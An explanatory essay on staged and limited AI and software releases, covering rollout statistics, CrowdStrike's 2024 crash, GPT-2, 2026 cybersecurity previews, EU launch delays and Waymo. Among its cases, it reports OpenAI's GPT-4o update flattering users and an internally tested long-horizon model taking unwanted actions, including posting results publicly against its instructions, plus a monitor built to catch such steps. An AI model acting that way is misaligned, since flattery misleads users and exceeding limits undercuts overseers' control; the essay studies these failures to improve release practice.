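A comparison between users with and without the release is most precise when the two groups are the same size. For a given number of users, comparing 1% with the other 99% leaves about five times as much uncertainty as an even split. Precision falls above 50%, so a company may go straight from half its users to all of them. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) sets out rules under which the share can only rise or drop to zero, automatic increases end at 50%, and the last step depends on whether the test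 has enough users to detect a real difference.

Apple's App Store lets developers release an update gradually over seven days on a fixed schedule, while Google's store lets them set their own. When the new version is better than the old one, a gradual release makes some users wait for the improvement, and these delays add up for a company that releases thousands of changes a year.

### Setting a budget for harm

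Many companies choose the percentages by rough rules of thumb. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, proposed an algorithm that calculates them. The company chooses two numbers beforehand: a budget B, which is the most harm it will accept during the rollout, and a tolerance δ, which is the chance it will accept of using up that budget. At each stage the algorithm admits as many users as it can, up to half, while keeping

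P(H ≥ B) ≤ δ

where H is the total harm over the whole rollout. Harm here means the difference between what happened to the users who got the new version and what would have happened to the same people with the old one. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the algorithm estimates it from the comparison group.

At first the estimate of harm is uncertain and the new version might be quite bad, so the algorithm admits few people. As results come in and the range of plausible harm narrows, it can admit more.

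Suppose a company will accept 1,000 extra complaints. After a first stage with 10,000 users, the results suggest that the new version causes at most 0.02 extra complaints per user. Those users may have used up 200 of the budget, and the remaining 800 would cover another 40,000 people. If the results had put the limit at 0.005, the next stage could take 190,000. (The real calculation is more careful about the uncertainty, and it divides δ among the stages. With a tolerance of 5% and ten equal stages, each stage gets about 0.5%.)

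Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on five kinds of simulated rollout, running each 5,000 times with a tolerance of 5%. In four of them, it exceeded the budget in about 1.2% of runs. In the fifth, the new version became more harmful at every stage, and the algorithm failed to keep the risk within the tolerance because it predicted each stage from the milder ones before it.

They also simulated a version that was harmful at first and then improved, as might happen if engineers fixed bugs during the rollout. With a small budget and a strict tolerance, the rollout sometimes never reached half the users. The rollout went faster when the company saved part of the budget for the later stages. A six-stage release at LinkedIn, where Mao worked, had followed roughly this pattern, although the data scientists who planned it had no explicit budget.

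The algorithm rests on the assumption that what happens to one user doesn't depend on which version other people have, which is often false for AI products. With Grok's image editing, people copied requests they had seen others make, and many of those harmed weren't users. The budget also covers only the harm the company measures. Li and colleagues had business results in mind, and they show how to combine several measures, for example by counting whichever one looks worst, but someone still has to think of the right measure first.

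### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike is an American security company whose software runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, it sent out a small update to its detection rules, and the computers that received it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million devices had crashed, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. That was under 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the crashed devices belonged to hospitals, airlines and other organisations that depended on them.

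CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why the tests had missed the fault. The rules had 21 fields, but the program that read them supplied only 20 values. In the tests and in every earlier release of these rules, the last field contained a wildcard that matched anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The July update was the first to put a specific criterion in that field, so the program tried to read the missing value and Windows crashed. An automatic checker had passed the update because it was designed for 21 values.

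CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes how the company already released its main software in stages. New versions went to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company did not stage its detection rules this way because they were meant for responding quickly to new attacks. A customer could therefore delay new versions of the software and still get new detection rules at the same time as everyone else.

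CrowdStrike's faulty update was close to an ideal case for a staged rollout, because practically every machine that received it stopped working. If the company had sent it to a random 1% of the same computers, about 85,000 would have crashed in those 78 minutes. Even a few hundred crashes would have revealed the fault, without a comparison group or a significance test.

The withdrawal was very fast, but it couldn't restart computers that had already crashed. It took ten days for about 99% of the Windows machines running the software to come back online, a share within the normal week-to-week variation. When damage is this quick and hard to undo, limiting the number of people exposed prevents far more harm than a rapid rollback.

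CrowdStrike has since released its detection rules in stages too. An update goes first to a "canary" group, then to wider and wider "rings" of computers. After each step, CrowdStrike waits for a period it calls "bake-in time", collects data on how the machines are running, and rolls the update back if it finds a problem. Customers can also choose when and where to accept new rules. CrowdStrike's August report doesn't give the size of the rings or the length of the waits. These are difficult to choose because customers who are waiting for a rule don't yet have its protection.

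### A flattering model that passed its trial

OpenAI did give its April 2025 update of GPT-4o to a small group of users first, and they liked it. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, and it could also encourage their anger, their doubts and their impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline:

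| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Before April 24 | Ran its tests and a trial with a small number of users |
| Thursday, April 24 | Began the general rollout |
| Friday, April 25 | Finished the rollout |
| Sunday, April 27 | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night changed its standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
| Monday, April 28 | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

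The trial was an A/B test, a random comparison of versions. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how they used the chatbot. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with over 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers made many candidate versions and gave real users the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. The clear winner was a version called HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

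Some of OpenAI's expert testers had doubts. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that HH felt off. OpenAI wrote that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for it in its release process, though Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to weigh a few experts' impressions against good numbers from users, and it gave the numbers more weight.

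A bigger or longer trial of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped. Many people enjoy flattery, at least for a while, so a flattering model gets better ratings and more return visits. With ten times as many users, OpenAI would have measured this preference more precisely and felt even surer about releasing HH. If OpenAI had used Li and colleagues' algorithm and measured harm by bad ratings, the algorithm would have increased the share of users who got HH as fast as it could.

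The trial's ratings were also a poor check because OpenAI had already trained the model to earn high ratings of the same kind, by adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward. OpenAI believes that this reward and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery.

The comparison group was also a problem, because its members presumably had the previous version, GG, which had been out since late March and was already too flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later blamed "the last couple of" updates. A staged rollout shows only how a new version differs from the old one, so a fault that grows a little with each release can go unnoticed every time. When OpenAI withdrew HH, it restored GG, because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

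The problem became obvious within two days of the general release. People complained publicly and in their own words. One user jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Users can't express a complaint like that with a thumbs-up button. People in the trial may not have known that they had a new version, but after April 25 they could compare their experiences with everyone else's.

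OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. For some updates, it also planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try a model and give direct feedback. Volunteers are a biased sample, so their ratings are less useful than those from a random trial, but they can explain what bothers them.

User preferences still influence how OpenAI adjusts its models. When it cut GPT-5.2's thinking time at two settings in January 2026, OpenAI said it had seen that users preferred faster responses. People notice speed immediately, but they may not notice that an answer has become slightly less reliable. The withdrawal of o4-mini's update in June 2025 is more encouraging because the warning came from a count of flagged content, which is a much more direct measure of harm than a count of satisfied users.

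### Limited use inside OpenAI

A company can also begin with its own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited, monitored use by employees of a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model, already known for disproving a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, took unwanted actions. OpenAI's tests, which suited models that work for shorter periods, had not covered these kinds of actions.

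OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It had found that the model got worse at remembering its instructions during long tasks, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that tracks the whole task, since a series of steps can cause harm even if each one looks acceptable. The monitor can pause the work and prompt the user to check it.

OpenAI then replayed some of the earlier situations with these safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious failure of the safeguards.

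This is good evidence that a small, closely watched stage can reveal problems that tests miss. Outsiders can't calculate how often the failures occurred because OpenAI didn't publish the number of employees or incidents, but failures that appeared in such limited use were probably not very rare. Employees are well placed to notice odd behaviour and report it to the people who built the model, but they can't represent users such as lonely teenagers or fraudsters.

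Limiting the number of users did not fully contain the effects either. In one case the model was supposed to share its results only inside the company, but it posted them on a public website. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other people had already seen the results and used them in their own work. An agent that can act on the internet may affect people far outside the group testing it, so counting its users can badly understate how many people are exposed.

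### What experts doubt about stages

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked 76 experts about 27 ways to reduce large-scale risks. One was to start with few users and applications and widen access as monitoring builds confidence in the model's safety. Several experts thought this would reveal problems early and leave time to improve the safeguards. Uuk and colleagues recommended eight measures as priorities, including outside audits before release and incident reporting, but gradual release wasn't among them.

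Only a quarter of the 303 experts invited to the survey took part, and just 8% of those worked in industry. Uuk and colleagues also told participants to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. Real staged releases may well be worse than the ones the experts had in mind. The written comments are still useful because they contain specific objections to compare with the cases above.

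One objection is that some risks appear only when a model has many users, or more varied ones. Random selection can make these risks harder to see because it scatters the early users. For example, an update that crashes every computer in a hospital may force it to turn patients away, but a trial on a random 1% of computers wouldn't reveal this because staff could use the others. Launching to a whole city or country at once can show more of these effects.

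Experts also pointed out that people with bad intentions can wait for the full release. Random selection may not keep them out of the early stage either. If the company assigned each account separately, someone with 200 accounts would have about an 87% chance of getting at least one into a stage open to 1% of users. They could practise there without drawing attention. A stage without incidents is therefore better evidence about accidents than about deliberate misuse.

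A stage can also create false assurance if it misses a major risk, as both companies' experience suggests. CrowdStrike listed earlier successful releases among its reasons for trusting the July update, though none had used the field that failed. OpenAI gave more weight to good scores from a small trial than to a warning that turned out to be right.

Several experts noted that staged release doesn't work for models that anyone can download. Uuk and colleagues' version of the measure would require a staged release through an API first, which could at least reveal some faults before the company gives up control of the copies. One expert worried about inequality, because some people would get a useful model before others.

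### How long AI companies' stages last

Outsiders mostly can't tell whether an AI company released a particular model or update in stages, by percentage of users, or how long those stages lasted. The GPT-4o update is one of the few cases with dates, and its general rollout took from Thursday to Friday. OpenAI said the earlier trial involved "a small number of our users", but didn't say how many or how long the trial lasted.

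A day is enough to catch a fault like CrowdStrike's if somebody is watching and the first group is small. It is far too short to catch the rare fault in the earlier example, which needed a 50-day stage.

Later announcements contain even less detail. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was "beginning the rollout" of GPT-5.6 Sol and that availability "may vary". In the October entry for GPT-6.1 Terra in its release notes (*ملاحظات الإصدار*), OpenAI listed the eligible plans and told customers they could use the model "as it reaches your account". Neither announcement included percentages, the length of any stage, or the results that would make OpenAI stop.

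OpenAI has been clearer when it restricts a model to chosen customers. 9to5Mac reported that the company released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first because of the model's cybersecurity abilities.

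## Releasing to vetted users first

A company may release a model to chosen users before the public, as with GPT-6 Astra, to observe how the model behaves in real use or to give other people time to prepare for what it can do.

Early access for vetted users is much more useful for preparation than for predicting what will happen when the public gets the model. Like a company's own staff, vetted users don't resemble the public, so a month without trouble at a bank is weak evidence that there will be no trouble elsewhere. But if the model can break into the bank's software, the bank's security engineers are among the people who most need to know early.

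### GPT-2 in four sizes

In 2019, OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing for several coherent paragraphs, to give people time to prepare. It trained four versions and published the smallest, with 124 million parameters (the numbers in the model's file), in February. The versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters followed in May, August and November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It hoped the nine months would let researchers work on countermeasures and let the public learn to trust text a little less.

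The vetted users were research groups at four institutions. Cornell University tested whether people believed the model's writing, and the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon studied the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied ways to detect its output. None of the four groups studied everyday use of the model.

Their results justified some of the worry. When the Cornell researchers picked the most readable fake news articles, people found those from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions it was about 75%, roughly the same as for real New York Times articles. Many readers noticed errors and explained them away. After the Middlebury group trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing, the model produced text consistent with each ideology. The extra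 training also made the text much harder for an existing detector to recognise.

OpenAI built its own detector, which was about 95% accurate on text from the largest version of GPT-2. Even at that accuracy, most of the articles a detector flags can be false positives if machine-written text is rare. If one in 100 articles on a website came from GPT-2, and the detector was 95% accurate on both human and machine writing, people would have written about five in six of the articles it flagged.

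OpenAI also watched forums where hate groups and propagandists organise. It found discussion of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, but no direct misuse. It acknowledged that it couldn't see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. This doesn't show whether the delay prevented misuse or GPT-2 was never dangerous enough to need one. The last wait, from August to November, probably achieved the least, since Cornell found a smaller difference in credibility between the two largest versions than between the two middle ones.

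### The limited releases of 2026

In 2026 AI companies limited releases mainly because their models had become very good at finding vulnerabilities, software flaws that attackers can use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on April 7 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and repair flaws before comparable models became common. Many people in software accepted this reasoning, including Willison (2026) in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds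 necessary to me*.

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare providers. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards good enough for a general release. According to the website mythos.one, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to Claude Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 lifts some of those safeguards for trusted partners. The restricted stage had lasted nine weeks, although preparation could continue after the public release for as long as the safeguards held.

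OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 was much shorter, at 13 days. It began on June 26 at the request of the US government, which went further than the voluntary reviews in a June executive order. Access was limited to a small group of partners, roughly 20 according to Quartz (2026), using the API and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Quartz also reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the model during the preview. General release followed on July 9 (Notebookcheck, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon reportedly had a limited stage of the same length, from September 30 to October 13.

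The GPT-5.6 preview was mostly for observing how well the safeguards worked. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company wanted to learn whether they constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still get their work done. Trusted partners can tell whether the safeguards interfere with legitimate work, because they notice when the model refuses a reasonable request. They have little reason to attack the safeguards, so OpenAI also used expert testers and automated attacks. The preview didn't include ChatGPT, so it couldn't show how the model would behave there.

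Twenty organisations are also a small sample. Even if OpenAI had picked them at random, a fault that affects one organisation in seven would have had a nearly 5% chance of affecting none of them.

### How long defenders need

Preparation time is useful only if defenders can finish their repairs. Somebody has to confirm that a reported flaw is real, the software's maintainers have to write a patch, and every user has to install it.

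Installation alone can take months. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the median repair time was 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting and 107 days for others. Those figures come from February 2026, before Mythos, and may have changed. Attackers are much faster. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes its figure from the security company Rapid7.

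| Period | Days |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, limited to partners | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, limited (reported dates) | 13 |
| Writing a patch for a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview (average, May 2026) | about 14 |
| Mythos Preview, before a public version | 63 |
| Repairing a flaw that attackers exploit (median) | 87 |
| Repairing any other flaw (median) | 107 |
| GPT-2, from the smallest version to the largest | about 270 |

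Suppose Mythos Preview found a flaw on April 7, the software's maintainers took two weeks to write a patch, and organisations then installed the patch at the speed Moody's measured for exploited flaws. Half of those organisations would still have been exposed about 100 days later, more than five weeks after Fable 5 came out. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days, so maintainers would not have finished writing the average patch before it ended.

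The two-week average is probably too low. When Anthropic gave that figure on May 22, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them, so the slowest repairs presumably weren't in the average yet. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

By November, most of the reviewing and patching was still to be done. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 possible flaws that its models had found in open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained only by volunteers. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports, some without outside review, to 680 projects. It knew of patches for 629 of those reports, or about 12%.

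VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count of 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and its count seems too low. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) puts the larger count at 421 in September, so maintainers had patched about 200 more in two months. At that pace, the other 4,458 reports would still take more than three years.

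Many of those reports will turn out to need no patch, but maintainers still have to examine them to find that out. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 from Anthropic. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Stenberg had examined 34 by early November and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. The models also overrate the severity of flaws. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

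Extra people to check reports would therefore help volunteers more than a longer limited release. KIberblick runs its own, much smaller search and verifies every flaw before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings.

Companies that own the code can fix it faster. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and that business customers used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Outsiders can't count most of the repairs that Glasswing partners make in their own products, so the open-source figures probably understate the project's benefit.

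It is also hard to say how much harm those repairs prevented. VulnCheck linked 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Garrity, who did the count, takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. But attacks would also be rare if defenders had patched the flaws in time. The evidence from GPT-2 was ambiguous in the same way.

Anthropic plans to give maintainers less time before it publishes the details of a serious flaw. From January 2027 it will wait 30 days instead of its usual 90, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The change makes sense if attackers with similar models would find the flaws within a month anyway, but it will be hard on a volunteer with 45 reports to read.

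### Favoured access and leaks

A company that picks the early users also decides who gets protection first. JPMorganChase had access to Mythos Preview from the day it was announced, while most of its smaller competitors had to wait. Solaiman (2023) warned in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that when a developer controls access, its decisions help concentrate power in a few large organisations. With GPT-5.6, the US government also knew who the early users were. OpenAI objected to making such previews the norm, partly because they keep the best tools from people who defend computer systems.

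Anthropic's figures support this objection. The company wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools, and it had admitted about 200 organisations by then.

The best reply is that a few well-chosen users can protect many others. When Mozilla patches Firefox, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people who have never heard of Mythos. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. This is a good reason to start with the makers of browsers and operating systems, but a weaker one for choosing one bank over another or leaving out a hospital that runs its own software.

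Leaks can end a limited release early. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image model Stable Diffusion on hosted machines and planned to publish the model's file later, but the file leaked after 12 days. Glasswing partners use the model through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider and hold no copy to leak, but an employee could still share a password or run searches for a friend. Solaiman nevertheless regards restricted access as a useful barrier, and a company that hosts the model can cut off an account it no longer trusts.

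### Small steps and rivals

Another objection is that each new model is only a little better than the last. If the public already has a model that finds nearly as many flaws, holding back its successor for nine weeks protects people only from the additional flaws the successor can find. Anthropic says that publicly available models can already find many vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones.

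Mythos Preview seems to have been more than a small step. Mozilla found over ten times as many vulnerabilities with it as it had two Firefox versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. The objection is right that pausing before each model would achieve little when models improve gradually. But a company that only compares each model with its predecessor may never find a reason to pause, just as OpenAI's comparisons couldn't reveal flattery that had built up over several updates. It would do better to decide beforehand which abilities call for a limited release, and hold back the first model that has them.

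Rivals are a more serious problem, because preparation time ends when anyone releases a comparable model without good safeguards. This happened to some extent even with GPT-2. Before OpenAI published the largest version, students at Brown University reproduced the model and released their own, partly to show that it was possible. A student in Munich who had also reproduced it decided against publishing after talking to other researchers.

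In 2026 a rival caught up with Anthropic much sooner than the company seemed to expect. On June 2 Anthropic wrote that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. On June 26 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of how well models turn flaws into working attacks. Sol reached the public 93 days after Glasswing began. It had safeguards, so its release didn't give those abilities to every attacker, but Anthropic's restrictions no longer determined who could get them.

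Models that anyone can download set a firmer deadline for defenders, since users can remove the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that these models are four to seven months behind the best ones in cybersecurity, down from six to ten, according to Poireault. Counting from the Glasswing announcement, that gave defenders until between early August and early November. That is enough time to patch a flaw and install the patch at the usual speed if somebody reports it early. But by the beginning of November, maintainers of open-source software had patched only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

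## Launching in some regions before others

A regional launch opens a product to everyone in some countries or cities before others. Unlike a release to a random 1% of users or to 20 vetted companies, it can show what happens to a school when every pupil gets a new chatbot in the same week. AI companies often release products by region, but rarely to learn from the early regions. Several chatbots and assistants reached the European Union late because of disputes over privacy and competition law. Waymo's robotaxis spread city by city because the cars can work only where somebody has prepared for them.

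### What a region can show

Some effects of a product appear only when most people in a place have it. If a chatbot is released to a random 1% of people, about ten pupils in a school of 1,000 will have it. Their teachers may never notice, and will go on setting essays as homework. If the whole city gets the chatbot, teachers may stop setting essays, which affects even the pupils who never use it.

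A region without the product provides a comparison. Suppose the share of pupils who fail a maths exam rises from 20% to 26% in the launch city, and from 21% to 23% in a similar city that doesn't have the chatbot yet. Both cities presumably sat the same slightly harder exam, so the estimated effect of the chatbot is

(26 − 20) − (23 − 21) = 4 percentage points

This estimate is less certain than you might expect from the number of pupils, because a teachers' strike or a flu outbreak affects a whole city at once. Adding cities therefore helps more than counting more pupils in the same two cities. Suppose the company picks one of 20 similar cities at random, and that city then has the largest rise in failures. If the chatbot had no effect, the chance of this would be one in 20. With five cities it would be one in five, even if ten million people lived in each. If the company instead picked three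 of six cities at random, the chance that those three had the largest rises would again be one in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three cities from six.

Companies seldom choose regions at random, and regions differ a lot. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where its cars operate, and 1.95 in Phoenix. If robotaxis launched in only one of these cities, comparing its crash rate with the other's would mix any effect of the robotaxis with a threefold difference that already existed between human drivers.

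Language is another difference. When Google brought its chatbot Bard to Europe and Brazil in July 2023, it also made Bard available in over 40 languages, including Arabic and Hindi, according to its announcement *Bard's latest update*. Months of public use in English were weak evidence of how Bard would answer in Hindi.

People can also get around online borders. gHacks' *Google Bard is finally available in Europe and Brazil* reports that Europeans could already reach Bard before the launch through a VPN, a service that makes a user appear to be in another country. Such access weakens both the protection a delayed launch gives and the comparison between regions. If 40% of people in the launch region use a product and 10% of people in the comparison region get it through a VPN, the difference between the regions will show only about three quarters of the effect. The product can also harm people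 in regions where nobody uses it, since somebody in a launch country can make a fake picture of a person anywhere.

### Late arrivals in Europe

The EU has had to wait for several well-known AI products:

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | about 4 months |
| Meta AI | autumn 2023 | March 2025 | about 18 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | April 2025 | about 5 months |
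| Siri AI on iPhones | September 2026 | not before 2027 | unknown |

Brinkmann (2023) reported in *Google forced to delay Bard rollout in the EU again* that Bard was available in 180 countries by June 2023. Google told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in the EU, that it would launch Bard in the EU that week. But according to Silicon Republic, the Commission had not seen a data protection impact assessment, in which a company sets out a product's privacy risks and how it will reduce them. Google postponed the launch by a month.

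The delay changed the product. Akin Gump's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023) quotes the Irish regulator as saying that Google had increased transparency and changed the controls for users, who could now opt out of some uses of their data. These changes answered the regulator's questions about privacy law, and nothing in its statement suggests that they came from faults people had found during four months of use elsewhere.

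Much depended on the regulator. On June 15, the same week as the Irish dispute, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2023) asked Google for its impact assessments, but British users already had Bard.

Meta delayed its AI assistant in Europe because of a dispute over training data. Meta AI, which is built into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, came out in the United States in autumn 2023. In June 2024 the Irish regulator asked Meta to postpone training its models on Europeans' public posts, after the privacy group NOYB complained to 11 national authorities, according to ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*. Meta argued that its models needed those posts to understand European languages and culture. It held the assistant back until March 2025, when ANSA's *Meta AI to be rolled out in Italy, EU* (2025) reported a launch in six languages.

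The European version handled only text, and Meta hadn't trained it on EU users' data, according to The Decoder's *Meta launches AI assistant in EU with limited features*. Europeans therefore couldn't use it to make or edit images, which would have prevented anything like the Grok episode on Meta's service. Meta doesn't seem to have intended this protection. It had decided to withhold its image-reading models from the EU but not from Britain, where any worry about what the models might do to people would have applied equally. The two have nearly identical data protection laws, but *Meta restricts multimodal models in the European Union due to privacy concerns* reports Meta's explanation that British regulators had been clearer about what the law required.

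The original dispute ended soon after the launch. Starting May 27, 2025, Meta planned to train AI on the public posts of Europeans who had not opted out, according to Fortune's *European users’ public content and conversations will be used by Meta* (2025).

In June 2024 Apple said that it might not release Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices, in the EU that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that requires the largest technology companies to give rivals equal access to their platforms. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, took the statement as an open admission that Apple was using AI to shut out competitors, as quoted in Macfarlanes' *Digital Markets Act casts uncertainty over EU launch of Apple Intelligence*.

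Apple's delay still spared European iPhone owners one fault. In December 2024 the BBC complained that an Apple Intelligence summary had attributed a false headline to it, and in January Apple switched off summaries for news apps. When the features reached European iPhones in April, news summaries were already off. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of use elsewhere improving the product Europeans received. Apple hadn't planned this benefit, just as nobody had planned for slow car sales to protect later buyers.

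The dispute has returned with Siri AI, Apple's new assistant, which can read a user's messages and act inside other apps. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) argues that the law would force the company to give every rival assistant the same access without adequate protection, and that attackers can hijack such assistants to steal passwords and photos. Apple offered to launch Siri AI and introduce a safer intermediary over 18 months to give rivals access. The European Commission refused. Its spokesman said that nothing in the law prevented a launch and that Apple had simply asked for an exemption, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026).

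Apple's security argument deserves to be taken seriously, but it is about rival assistants. Apple was willing to give Europeans Siri AI itself straight away, and did so on Macs. *Siri AI* (Aymeric, 2026) also cites a Bloomberg report that Apple was counting on frustrated customers to turn against the regulators. The Commission's objection points to a real conflict, because introducing access for other assistants gradually might be safer but would give Siri AI an 18-month head start on every competitor.

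None of these delays was part of a staged rollout for safety, because the companies didn't name any result from the first countries that would decide when Europe got the product. The dates depended on talks with regulators. Europeans did get later versions, with any fixes the companies had made by then, but they also went without useful products for months.

Even this accidental buffer applies only when a product first launches in a region. Once an app is available in Europe, the company can replace its model there on the same day as everywhere else. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT's main chat to GPT-6 worldwide.

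### Waymo's expansion, city by city

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023, and began limited operation in Austin in 2024. Waymo publishes its crash record for each area. These are the figures through June 2026:

| Area | Driverless miles | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Same, human drivers | Difference |
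|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 95% rarer, which works out at about three where human drivers would have had 58.

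These are the company's own comparisons, and they include an estimate of the injury crashes that human drivers never report. But the independent study of 50 million miles that TechSpot described found nearly the same reduction in injury crashes. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, found 81% fewer injury crashes between 2021 and 2024. For all crashes serious enough to be reported to police, the reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. Waymo had only just started in Austin, so a few crashes either way could have changed that result. Even so, the differences between cities show why a good record in Phoenix doesn't guarantee one in the next city.

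Waymo's record also covers a limited range of conditions. None of the five areas gets much snow, and Quartz notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. People in snowy cities have therefore not been exposed to whatever the cars might do on ice, and nobody can learn much about it from the 271 million miles.

Crash counts can also leave out effects on a city. In March 2026, a Waymo car in Austin blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting. Delays like this rarely appear in the crash reports Waymo must send to the government, but residents notice them.

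### The freeway closures of 2026

Waymo added freeways later, as a separate stage. It tested the cars on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads, and worked out procedures with the California Highway Patrol, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. The injury comparison uses surface streets as the human baseline, so the good results above don't help much in judging how the cars handle freeways.

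The first incidents in Waymo's recall report to NHTSA happened in Phoenix, where one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past signs for closed ramps into freeway construction zones. Waymo suspended freeway driving in Phoenix and made changes to help the cars recognise and respond to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. In some cases the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

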